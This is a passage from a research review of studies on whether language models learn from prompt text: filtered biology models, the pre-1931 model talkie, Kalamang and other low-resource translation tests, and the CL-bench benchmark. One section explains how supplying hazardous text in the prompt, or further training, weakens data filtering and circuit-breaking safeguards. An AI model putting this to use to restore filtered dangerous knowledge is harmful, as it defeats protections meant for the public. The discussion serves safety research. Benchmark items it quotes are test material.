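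The result also seems hard to reconcile with Glarou and Jaggi's medical model, which caught up with its twin after far less further training, but they measured how well the model predicted articles rather than how well it answered exam questions. Marosi and Antal also point out that 300 million tokens is only 0.055% of the amount the models in *Deep Ignorance* were originally trained on.

### Python for a model from 1930

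The other experiment gave the model a much harder task. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the date because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States. The cutoff also means that talkie should know nothing about digital computers, since Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers, which laid much of the theory behind them, appeared in 1936.

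They also trained a modern counterpart using the same architecture and amount of computing power, but on web pages, some of which contain code. For the programming test, they trained several of these pairs at different sizes.

The test was HumanEval, a standard set of short Python programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function (a small program that takes an input and returns a result) and an English description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the completed function on test cases. Levine and colleagues put several randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt to show the historical models at least what a program looks like.

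They scored the models by pass@100, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. This is a generous measure. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 is

1 − (1 − p)^100

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 63% when p is 1% and 95% when p is 3%. A model that gets a problem wrong 97 times out of 100 will therefore nearly always receive full credit for it. Pass@100 is good at detecting weak ability, but a high score doesn't show that a model can solve problems reliably.

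Even by this measure, the historical models did far worse than their modern twins, which themselves solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. Every correct program from a historical model was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

### One changed character

Levine and colleagues show one success in full. The prompt contains the complete function encode_shift, which encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so "a" becomes "f", and wrapping around at the end. The model has to write decode_shift, the function that decodes the message.

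If the letters have positions from 0 for "a" to 25 for "z", the encoding function computes

new position = (old position + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. The letter "y" is at position 24. Adding 5 gives 29, the remainder is 3, and the result is "d". Talkie copied the line and changed the plus sign to a minus:

new position = (old position − 5) mod 26

Starting from "d", this gives 3 − 5 = −2. In Python, the remainder of −2 after division by 26 is 24, so the result is "y" again and the program works.

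Levine and colleagues think the solution suggests an understanding of inverse functions, meaning operations that undo one another. This is plausible, because ciphers and the fact that subtraction undoes addition were known long before 1930, and the words "encode" and "decode" are a strong hint. The model would have had to connect knowledge it already had to a notation it had never seen, which is a small but real achievement.

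But a model that tends to copy the nearest example with small random changes would also produce the minus sign sometimes, and with 100 attempts it would need to do so only once. It would help to know how many of the attempts contained this change. If 60 did, the model had probably understood the task, but if only one did, it may have been lucky.

The model was also lucky that Python gives 24 as the remainder of −2 after division by 26. Some languages, including C and Java, give −2, and the same line would fail there for the first five letters of the alphabet. Talkie could have learned Python's convention from a textbook, but had no obvious way to infer it from an encoding function that only adds and so never produces a negative number.

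The main weakness of the experiment as a test of learning from a book is that it gave Talkie only a few example functions. These show what programs look like but leave the reader to guess what each symbol does. A textbook explains the symbols one at a time, gives the rule for negative remainders, and sets exercises in order of difficulty. Talkie's poor score is evidence about learning a programming language from a few unexplained examples, which would also be hard for a person from 1930. Learning a new programming language from a prompt is much easier for a model that can already program.

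A textbook would not have fit in Talkie's context window. *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, a page for a converted copy of the model, gives the window as 2,048 tokens, which is about 1,500 words, or a few pages. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on sequences of the same length, so those models could be given an abstract but not a chapter.

### Slow gains, bad scans and leaked history

Levine and colleagues report that the historical models improved slowly but steadily at the programming test as they got larger. This is weak evidence that a large enough model could learn programming from its prompt. All the correct solutions were one-liners or small edits, so the gains could come from more accurate copying. The evidence would be stronger if the larger models had begun to write programs of several lines that were unlike the examples.

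The difference between talkie and its twin also overstates the effect of missing the domain, because the two models differ in more than their knowledge of computers. Software has to convert scans of old books into text, and the results can be very bad. In one controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same computing power. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. A model that has read a great deal of garbled text may be worse at copying brackets and symbols exactly, which programs require.

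On general benchmarks, about half of talkie's deficit disappeared when Levine and colleagues left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Talkie performed about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but some deficit remained elsewhere. At least some of the difference in programming probably came from the same causes.

Leakage, by contrast, makes a historical model look better than it should. Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A smaller version could name the American president in 1936 and describe his legislation. Leakage usually comes from books misdated in library records and old books with modern introductions.

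*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces another source of leakage. Libraries often list a journal under the year of its first volume, so a filter that relies on this date will let in every later volume. Because of such a record, the paper's historical model, which was meant to have no knowledge of anything after 1913, had learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. A mathematics or engineering journal founded in the nineteenth century could let in articles on computing in the same way.

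Luo and colleagues also tested how much material from after talkie's cutoff had leaked into its training data. They asked its conversational version about historical events and counted an answer as fully correct if it gave the right year and some real information. Talkie's answers were fully correct for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and 0.0% of those after it. When the year was ignored, it described 0.9% of the later events correctly. Leakage on this scale probably didn't help much with Python, and talkie would presumably have written more than one line of code if its training data had included a programming manual.

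### Other historical models

Luo and colleagues' model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a context window of 8,192 tokens. The window can hold about 6,000 words, or a short chapter, but the model is worse at reading than talkie. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43%, talkie scored 56%, and a modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 77%.

The style of a text can apparently affect a model's performance almost as much as its subject, which is a problem for anyone giving a modern textbook to a historical model. In one experiment, the researchers took common-sense test questions about timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and rewrote some of them in the prose of about 1800. On the rewritten questions, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern 4-billion-parameter model's fell from 66% to 54%. A fair programming textbook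 for talkie would therefore have to be written in the English of the 1920s, with examples from bookkeeping and telegraphy.

Researchers have built several other models of this sort. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918 and lists earlier projects, including Ranke-4B, a series with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A series like that could allow a better experiment than a comparison with a model trained on the modern web. For example, penicillin came into use as a drug in the early 1940s, so researchers could give a long account of it to a model with an earlier cutoff and compare that model with the one trained on text up to 1946. Both would have trained on scanned paper and old-fashioned prose, so fewer other differences would affect the results. However, the later model's training data might include too little about penicillin to make it a demanding comparison.

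In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they hoped to release a model that summer at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. A model of that quality with a longer context window could take something close to Byrnes's test. Researchers could give Turing's paper to a model trained only on text from before 1931 and ask it to find the errors or prove the next theorem. Levine and colleagues suggest a different test, meant to measure originality, which asks whether such a model could invent the theory of computation itself.

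### Why the two results differ

| | *Deep Ignorance* | talkie |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from training | Hazardous biology | Everything after 1930, including computers |
| Related knowledge still there | Much of ordinary biology | Arithmetic, algebra, ciphers |
| Text in the prompt | An abstract that contains the answer | A few Python functions, without explanation |
| Task | Choose the right answer | Write a working program |
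| Result | Close to the unfiltered twin | Far below the web-trained twin |

Text in the prompt may well restore facts and not competence, but the table doesn't prove it, because the models differ in every row and any of those differences could account for some of the result. Talkie might have done well if the questions had been about facts in the prompt, such as what a certain symbol does according to a paragraph of explanation. *Deep Ignorance*'s filtered model might have done badly if it had needed to combine three abstracts to predict the outcome of an experiment that none of them described.

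The most useful next step would be to swap the tasks. Levine and colleagues could give talkie a two-page introduction to Python, which would just about fit in its context window, and ask it both look-up questions and new problems. Someone could run the same test in a harmless field on a filtered model and its twin. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, and talkie-lm's project listing, *talkie 13b*, includes the modern twin for this comparison. If the filtered model matched its twin on the look-up questions but fell behind on the new problems, with everything else held constant, the case for a difference between facts and competence would be much stronger.

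The row on related knowledge bears on the disagreement between Amodei and Byrnes. The filtered biology model was trained on text about cells, infections and laboratory work, so it had most of the background needed to understand an abstract and lacked a small set of topics that build on it. That is close to the situation Amodei has in mind. Talkie had no knowledge of computers, which is closer to Byrnes's case, and it made almost no progress. Both results fit what each man would have predicted, so they give neither a reason to change his mind.

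The models' size is another reason for caution. They have 6.9 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on far less text than the leading models of 2026, and talkie's builders rate it below GPT-3. The biology result should carry over to stronger models, because they will find look-up questions even easier. It is much less safe to assume that stronger models would fail as talkie did, because models have become much better at using a prompt since GPT-3.

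### What this means for data filtering as a safeguard

The biology result is a problem for developers who filter training data to make models safer. A filtered model can still answer questions about dangerous material if the material is in its prompt, and many AI systems can now search the web and add what they find to their own prompts.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues had raised this problem earlier, in the 2024 paper *Ununlearning*, which argues that unlearning is not sufficient for regulating content in advanced generative AI. Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model after training, and "ununlearning" is their name for its reversal. O'Brien and colleagues cite the paper for the point that a model need not know harmful information to provide it. The point also applies to filtering, because a prompt can supply the knowledge whether it was deleted from the weights or never learned.

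O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find dangerous text with a search tool, a person could use the same tool and read the text without the model, so the model probably adds little. This argument is convincing for the questions in their own test. They designed those questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so someone who has it doesn't need the model's help.

The reply is weaker for anything harder than looking up a fact. A non-expert who finds a technical paper may need months of study to understand and use it. If a filtered model could read the same paper and several textbooks, understand them, and solve the practical problems they leave open, all in minutes, it would give the person much more than the text. Filtering out a whole field therefore removes most of the danger if Byrnes is right that a model lacking the field cannot become an expert by reading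 about it, but if a textbook in the prompt can restore competence, filtering mainly means that people have to find the textbook first.

Even then, leaving the domain out of training would offer some protection, because a user has to know which texts to look for, and the most dangerous details may not be in any public text. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also watch for such material in prompts and search results. Nobody can do that for a model that people have downloaded, which is the kind O'Brien and colleagues most wanted to protect.

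O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, circuit breaking, covers some of this weakness. It trains a model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it processes text on a hazardous topic and stays the same on other topics. A model trained this way did badly on the biology questions even with the answer in its prompt. Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject but able to read about it, while circuit breaking damages its ability to read about the subject. But further training easily undoes circuit breaking, while the ignorance from filtering lasts longer, so they recommend using both. None of their models withstood further training combined with text in the prompt.

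Filtering is still useful alongside methods that stop a model from using dangerous text, because the existing methods fail some of the time. When one fails, the user of an unfiltered model gets everything the model learned in training, while the user of a filtered model gets help only with the text they provided. A reliable method would make filtering redundant, because a developer could apply it to an unfiltered model and stop that model from using its own dangerous knowledge as well.

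The same weakness could be useful to companies that keep their weights private. Some researchers have good reasons to ask about hazardous biology, since much of it is also needed for work on vaccines and outbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter this knowledge out of the model, keep it in a separate library, and let the model search the library only for trusted users. Everyone would use the same model, and the company could add or withdraw texts without retraining it.

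The arrangement looks workable for facts, and the open-book scores are direct evidence for it. Its security depends on what is in the library. If the texts are published papers, an untrusted user can find them elsewhere and paste them in, so restricting access to the library achieves little unless the company also checks what people paste.

It is less certain how useful the filtered model and its library would be to trusted users. A vaccine researcher can already search the literature, and needs help noticing when an experiment won't work. If reading restores facts but not competence, the model could look up information but would be poor at spotting such problems, and the company would have made its product worse for the people it trusts most. The reserved weights that Shilov and colleagues used for Spanish suggest an alternative. A company could train the hazardous knowledge into a separate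 part of the network and switch that part on only for trusted users, who would then have a model that had learned the subject in training.

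## Can a model learn a language from one grammar book?

Kalamang is a language with around 130 speakers, most of them on the largest of the Karas Islands, off West Papua in Indonesia. Almost no Kalamang text exists online, so a model's training data should contain very little of it even without filtering. The linguist Eline Visser published a grammar of the language in 2022. A year later, Garrett Tanzer, Visser and colleagues built Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a test based on that grammar. A model gets the grammar in its prompt and translates sentences between Kalamang and English.

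*Cartridges* (2025), which describes a way to compress the same book, reports that the test also supplies a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. Visser wrote the grammar, which is about 500 pages long, for linguists rather than learners. One passage explains that the ending *-et* turns *leng*, "village", into *lenget*, "villager", which becomes *lengetat* when it is the object of the verb. Example sentences follow, each with a gloss that gives the meaning of every part of every word. The gloss for *Bal se sorat koraru* is "dog, already, fish + object, bite", and the translation is "The dog has bitten the fish."

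Translation is a better test of competence than the questions in *Deep Ignorance*, because the answer isn't in the prompt. The model has to find the words, choose their endings and put them in order. The scoring method determines how much of this a score reflects.

### How chrF marks a translation

The usual measure, chrF, counts the runs of one to six characters that a translation has in common with a reference translation. P is the fraction of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference, and R is the fraction of the reference's runs that also occur in the translation. Both are averaged over the six run lengths.

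chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

In Kalamang, *mu kiem* means "they run". Suppose a model writes *ma kiem*, with the pronoun for "he" or "she". Without the space, each version has six letters. Five of the six single letters match, as do three of the five pairs, two of the four runs of three and one of the three runs of four. None of the runs of five or six match. The average is (5/6 + 3/5 + 2/4 + 1/3 + 0 + 0)/6, or 0.38. P and R are equal here, so the score is 38.

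The model in this example got the subject wrong, but a translation with almost the right meaning can score lower. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Manchu. The reference was "From there onwards beasts were plentiful", and the model's translation, "From this point forward, wild animals are abundant", scored 24. Averages over many sentences are more reliable, but a score of 50 could still come from a good translator whose word choices differ from the reference or from a bad one with a dictionary.

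### Half the book and the whole book

In the original test, the best model scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, and a linguist working from the same materials scored 57.0 (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025, *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*). Models in 2023 could not fit the whole grammar in their context windows. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could in 2024, and it scored 59.1, slightly higher than the linguist.

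Several developers have since used MTOB to show how well their models handle long prompts. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, compares six models given no book, half the book (81,000 tokens in all) and the whole book (133,000). Meta gives scores for its Llama 4 models with half the book and with the whole book, and Shaw and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These are chrF scores for translation into Kalamang.

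| Model | No book | Half the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | – | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17 | 54 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 54 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 | 50 | 53 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6 | 52 | 52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen-Long | 17 | 48 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 54 | – |

All of these models are well over a year old and weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the scores are a lower bound on what a model can now do. MTOB also has only 50 short sentences in each direction. Shaw and colleagues put the standard deviation of GPT-4.1's score at about three points, so most of the differences near the top of the table, including Gemini's lead over the linguist, could be due to chance.

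The gain from having the book is far too large to be chance. Adding the second half of the book had much less effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained four points, while Qwen-Long and Llama 4 Maverick lost two or three. If the models were learning Kalamang as a student would, by working through an account of the whole language, leaving out half the book should have mattered more.

Scores for translation into English are harder to compare because *MiniMax-01* uses a different measure for that direction. With the whole book, Llama 4 Maverick scored 47 on chrF, lower than its score into Kalamang, even though it is far better at English. One likely reason is that a fluent writer of English can phrase a sentence in many ways, and chrF rewards only similarity to the reference translation.

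The first column of the table is a check for leakage. MiniMax's developers searched their own training data, found very little Kalamang, and suspect that their rivals' data contained more. They may be right, but a model can score above zero without knowing any Kalamang, by copying names and guessing at loanwords (the Kalamang for "tradition" is *adat*, as in Indonesian). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored twice as high as GPT-4o with no book but had no advantage with half the book, so whatever it already knew made little difference.

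The recovered share can't be calculated for Kalamang, because nobody has enough Kalamang text to train an unfiltered twin. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) made a rough substitute in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. They used Google Translate to turn the English test sentences into Dutch, German, French and Spanish, then had the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash translate between those languages and English. It scored far above 50 on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs. Its best scores for Kalamang, with every kind of help, were 44 and 47. Machine-made references are probably easy for another machine to match, which exaggerates the gap, but a large part of it must be real.

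### Taking the book apart

Aycock and colleagues asked which part of the book had helped. The grammar formats example sentences and word pairs differently from explanations, so the researchers could separate them into two files. The explanations were more than four times as long. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash one of the files, the whole book, or other materials, and scored its translations with chrF++.

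| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five examples for each word in the sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The grammar book's explanations added nothing to its examples when the model translated into English. They added 3.6 points when it translated into Kalamang, but only 0.7 after Aycock and colleagues tidied the examples and set out the glosses clearly. Choosing a few examples that shared words with the sentence being translated worked even better for translation into Kalamang, and needed about 800 tokens instead of 100,000.

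Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all of the improvement comes from the examples. That is a fair summary of what happens when a model has both the examples and the explanations. But the explanations alone produced half of the whole book's gain in translation into Kalamang and about two-thirds of its gain in translation into English.

The explanations may have helped the model translate by supplying vocabulary rather than by teaching grammar. For example, a model can learn from the passage about villagers that *lenget* means "villager" while ignoring the rule about endings. Aycock and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how much of the test sentences' vocabulary each of 17 prompts contained. A straight line relating this measure to the translation score accounted for 84% of the variation in scores into Kalamang and 87% into English, and the explanations fell close to the line,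 as the other prompts did. The explanations therefore probably taught the model little beyond vocabulary, though an analysis of only 17 prompts could easily miss a small benefit.

The word list supports the same conclusion. It has no sentences and hardly any grammar, yet it gave the model most of the improvement that the whole book did. A program that replaced each word with its dictionary entry, without a language model, scored 19 when translating into Kalamang. So the model used the list with some skill, but much of what MTOB measures is the ability to look up words.

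### Where grammatical knowledge did help

Aycock and colleagues repeated the experiment on a standard set of 1,012 sentences with Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini had already seen in training. For Nepali, neither the book's examples nor its explanations made much difference. Translating into Guarani, the model scored 26.6 with no book, 25.8 with only the examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with only the explanations. These results are weaker evidence than the Kalamang results, because a description of a language is not much use to a model that can already translate it. But they do suggest that long explanations can make translations worse.

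Two further tasks depended more on grammar. In one, the model had to tell a genuine Kalamang sentence from a copy with some words swapped or shuffled. In the other, it had to write the gloss for a sentence. Adding the book's explanations to the examples again didn't improve the results. In the gloss task, the model got 45.4% of word parts right with the examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone.

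A different kind of explanation did help. Linguists have filled in a standard questionnaire, Grambank, for thousands of languages, with questions such as whether the language has definite articles (English does, Kalamang doesn't). Aycock and colleagues put the answers for English and Kalamang in the prompt, with a short account of what each question means. The model did best on both tasks when the prompt also included the examples. They conclude that models can use grammar if it comes in a suitable form.

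The gains are very small. The questionnaire raised the gloss score from 45.4% to 46.1% on a test of 447 words, a difference of a few word parts. In the sentence task, the improvement was at most three percentage points. The result is encouraging, but testing another hundred sentences could reverse it.

### Manchu in code

Models given a 500-page grammar may simply have failed to find the right page. Pei and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of Manchu, an official language of China's Qing dynasty that is now close to extinction. From two grammar books, they prepared excerpts on 26 features of the language. A program split each Manchu word into a stem and suffixes, identified which features the sentence contained, and put only the relevant excerpts in the prompt.

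Pei and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 337 sentences into English, giving it one more resource at a time. Its chrF score was 22 with no help, 32.7 with dictionary entries and 33.7 with ten similar sentences as well. Adding grammar excerpts left the score between 33.1 and 33.8, depending on the book. Asking the model to analyse each sentence step by step before translating made the result slightly worse.

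The experiment added the grammar after the dictionary and the examples, so any benefit it shared with them was credited to them. The dictionary entries also included explanations of the suffixes, which raised the score by about one point. Suffixes are a large part of the grammar in a language that builds its words out of them. A fairer summary might be that short explanations attached to the words in the sentence helped a little, while longer ones about general features did not.

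Pei and colleagues also tested whether the models were relying on Manchu they had learned in training. They replaced each vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant, so that *amban* became *encep*, and did the same in the dictionary and the example sentences. This made any Manchu learned in training useless. Scores fell only slightly for most models, which means the models were mostly translating from what was in the prompt. Scores fell more for DeepSeek-V3, whose training data probably included more Manchu.

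### Kanuri and a second linguist

Shaw and colleagues thought a grammar might be more useful for unusual subjects, where the example sentences lack the words and patterns needed. They chose Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. They scanned its main grammar, which was published in 1981 and existed only on paper. The text came to more than 300,000 tokens and contained 2,001 translated sentences. They gave GPT-4.1 a dictionary and either the whole grammar or just those sentences, then had it translate English sentences about everyday matters and about health and humanitarian aid.

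The grammar didn't help with either subject. With the sentences alone, the model scored 19.2 on the everyday set and 24.3 on the humanitarian set, and with the whole grammar it scored 17.7 and 23.4. All four scores are far below those for Kalamang. GPT-4.1 reached 33 on simple sentences from a Kanuri phrasebook, so sentence difficulty explains some of the difference, and MTOB's short sentences probably inflate the Kalamang scores.

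The study is especially useful because it had human judges. Kanuri speakers saw two translations of a sentence, one by a native speaker, and chose the more natural. To judge meaning, other translators turned both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original. A translator as good as a native speaker would be chosen half the time. Shaw and colleagues double the percentages so that a perfect result is 100. This report gives the undoubled percentages for the everyday sentences because they are easier to read.

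| Translator | chrF | Preferred for fluency | Preferred for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the whole grammar | 17.7 | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 with the sentences only | 19.2 | 8% | 14% |
| Linguist with the whole grammar | 19.3 | 6% | 13% |

None of the models had learned Kanuri in any ordinary sense. For example, one sentence advised people to stay away from anyone shouting in public. GPT-4.1's Kanuri version, translated back into English, read "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

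The linguist's results may be the most important in the table. He knew almost no Kanuri beforehand. For each of 102 sentences, he wrote a gloss in English, looked up the words, used the grammar's table of contents to find the relevant sections, and revised. He did about as well as the model did without the grammar, although a trained reader of grammars should have got more out of the book than the model if there was more to get.

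MTOB and this study each tested a single linguist, so neither can show what people in general could do. Aycock and colleagues raise two other doubts about the MTOB baseline. The linguist could have learned from the test sentences while translating them, and when Google evaluated Gemini 1.5, the same person rated both the model's translations and their own. Both linguists also worked through a set of sentences with a book to consult, rather than studying the language for a few months. Because the comparison is with a person using a reference work, Gemini's score of 59 doesn't mean that it learns languages as well as people do.

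### Practice in using a language book

Other studies mostly agree about grammars. Shaw and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Hus and Antonios Anastasopoulos on 16 languages, in which GPT-4 Turbo, given a dictionary and example sentences, nearly always did worse when the full grammar was added. In at least one exception, *Can LLMs Help Create Grammar?* (2024), adding a formal grammar to the prompt improved every tested model's translation from English into Moklen, an endangered language of Thailand.

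Models may also fail to use grammars because their training never required it. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, had two small models practise translation with other languages. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few example sentences and two passages from a grammar, and the model's reward was the chrF score of its translation. The 4-billion-parameter model's score for translation into Kalamang rose from 26 to 35, though it had not practised on Kalamang. It also improved on four other unfamiliar languages. Ordinary training on correct translations helped much less with Kalamang and made the model worse at the other four, apparently because the model memorised the languages it practised on.

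So using a language book is partly a skill that a model can learn in training and apply to a new language. But this model still got little from the grammar. The scores below are for versions that each practised and took the test without one of the three resources.

| Resources supplied | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| No grammar passages | 33.2 | 38.2 |
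| No example sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None | 17.0 | 19.7 |

The grammar may have helped more if its passages had been selected differently. Šnajdr and colleagues chose the two passages that shared the most characters, in the same order, with the sentence to be translated. A search like that finds passages that mention the same words, but it could easily miss the one with the rule the translator needs.

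### Rules without examples

An invented language makes it easier to test whether a model can translate from rules alone, because the rules can be complete and the correct answer is certain. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, generated pairs of such languages. Each grammar is a list of paired rules. In a miniature grammar for English and Japanese, one rule pairs "the box" with *hako wo*, and another pairs verb-object order with object-verb order, so "I open the box" becomes *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. The researchers gave the models the rules and one sentence to translate, with no examples, and counted a translation as correct only if every word was right.

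OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Aycock and colleagues' result, that models can't translate from a description at all. But accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of rules to the several thousand that a human language would need. It also fell as sentences got longer, noticeably beyond 20 words.

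Some of the decline with length would occur even if the model were equally accurate on every word. If it has a 98% chance of getting each word right, independently of the others, it will get a ten-word sentence completely right about 82% of the time (0.98^10) and a 50-word sentence about 36% of the time (0.98^50). A measure like chrF would hardly change between the two, which fits Petty and colleagues' finding that such measures made the translations look much better than they were.

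The mistakes were mostly in vocabulary. The models chose the wrong word from the right language, left words untranslated or omitted them. Changing the word order between the two languages made no noticeable difference, so the models could apply the word-order rule, which a textbook would spend a chapter on. Looking things up is easy for a question about a single abstract, but translating a 30-word sentence may take 30 correct look-ups in a list of thousands.

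The models also had trouble with verb endings that agree with the subject and with unfamiliar scripts. With the same kind of grammar, GPT-5 did best when the target language used the Latin alphabet, worse with Cyrillic and worse again with Hebrew. With Hebrew vowel marks it got nothing right, even on three-word sentences. That result is suspicious, because a computer can store the same marks in more than one order, and an exact comparison might count a different order as an error. Still, the rules were no harder when the alphabet changed, so part of the models' success with Latin letters must come from having produced so much similar text in training.

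### Why examples did more than explanations

Much of the evidence against grammar comes from measures that grammatical errors barely affect. In Visser's example *ma sontum lengetat merengguen*, "He gathered the village people," a translator who ignored the rule about objects would wrongly write *lenget* instead of *lengetat* but still score 85 on chrF. Getting the word for "village" wrong would lower the score far more. A prompt full of vocabulary will therefore look better than one full of rules.

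The measure can't easily explain everything, though. The Kanuri judges were native speakers choosing the more natural sentence, so they would have noticed wrong endings, and they preferred the grammar-based translations no more often than the others. The difference was only a few sentences, too few to show that the grammar did harm. The linguist's results suggest that the book is also part of the problem. A descriptive grammar records how a language works for people who compare languages, so someone who wants to write a sentence in that language has to work backwards from the description. Petty and colleagues' rules are written for producing sentences, and GPT-5 could follow them as long as there weren't too many.

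A course for learners, with graded lessons and exercises, would be a fairer test of whether a model can learn from explanations. Aycock and colleagues mention an earlier attempt at a textbook-style prompt, which did little better than example sentences. They also trained a small translation model on the grammar's example sentences, and it translated into Kalamang nearly as well as Gemini did with the whole book in its prompt. *SIEVE* (2026) uses the same book to test another way of training on a text.

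Every model in these studies had already learned English in training, along with a lot about linguistics and other languages. It had learned what dogs, fish and biting are, and that some languages mark the object of a verb with an ending. A model could learn so much from an example sentence in Kalamang because little besides the form was new. In Byrnes's terms, Kalamang adds a few thousand new words but very few new concepts.

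That limits how far the result applies to other textbooks. A grammar book's example sentences come with translations into a language the model already knows, but there is no such translation for an eigenvector, so a reader new to the concept depends on the explanation. If models learn mainly from examples and little from explanations, a linear algebra textbook should be harder for them to use than a grammar of Kalamang.

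## Can a model apply an unfamiliar rule system from its manual?

The Kalamang grammar came with translated sentences for a model to imitate. A legal code, a game's rulebook or a software manual mostly states rules that the reader must apply to new cases, which is closer to learning from a textbook.

The main test of this ability is CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University released in February. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, each a document or set of documents placed in the prompt. Domain experts wrote the material and spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

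The experts used three methods to make sure models had not already learned the material in training. They invented some of it, including a programming language with its own syntax and a fictional country's whole legal system, with precedents. They altered other material, for example by changing a historical event or a mathematical definition. They took the rest from obscure or very recent sources, such as manuals for new products. This last method will work less well over time, because later models may have trained on the same manuals.

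The contexts average 10,400 tokens, or about 7,800 words, and the longest is 65,000 tokens. Most are therefore the length of a manual or a chapter, not a textbook. About half of the tasks come in sequences, where a later task depends on the solution to an earlier one.

### All-or-nothing grading

For each task, the experts wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements, called rubrics, with an average of 16.6 per task. One rubric, for example, requires the answer to give the production budget of a *Star Wars* film as stated in a particular source. GPT-5.1 checks the answer against every rubric, and the task counts as solved only if the answer passes all of them. If each rubric result r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

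task score = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

so one zero makes the whole score zero. According to the code page for Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench*, only the final answer counts, not the reasoning before it, and an empty answer is a failure.

Two other models agreed with GPT-5.1's grading more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 graded answers found the grading more than 90% accurate. That is good for an automatic grader, but even a 5% error rate matters when the best model solves only about a quarter of the tasks.

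### Scores with and without the context

Dou and colleagues first gave GPT-5.1 a sample of 1,000 tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9% of them. So the experts wrote tasks that a model can't solve from memory, though the strict grading exaggerates this a little, since a model that knew half the answer would also score zero.

With the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of all the tasks, the best result among ten leading models of the time. The average was 17.2%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%.

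| Kind of task | Examples of what the context contains | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Fictional legal systems, new financial instruments | 18% | 25% |
| Rule systems | Games, mathematical formalisms, programming languages | 17% | 24% |
| Procedures | Product manuals, software documentation | 19% | 24% |
| Discovery and simulation | Experimental data, virtual environments | 12% | 18% |

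There is no good standard for judging whether these scores are as poor as they sound. Nobody can train an unfiltered twin on the law of a country that doesn't exist, so the recovered share is unknown. Dou and colleagues did not test people either, and even a careful person with seventeen requirements to satisfy would probably miss one fairly often. The experts who wrote the material already knew it, and other people might lack the background to follow it. Dou and colleagues suggest giving novices a fixed time to study each context, which would be a very useful comparison.

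### A hazardous delivery by drone

One context is the documentation for an invented software development kit (SDK), a set of ready-made functions for controlling a company's delivery drones. The SDK has modules for navigation, payload and safety. The model has to turn an operator's instructions into pseudocode, a simplified program, and explain its choices. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only functions from the documentation.

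The operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind. He tells the model to skip the safety checks with a function called force_launch_override(), which doesn't exist. A correct answer has to do several things:

1. refuse to use the function, because the documentation doesn't contain it
2. write out a complete delivery that follows the rules
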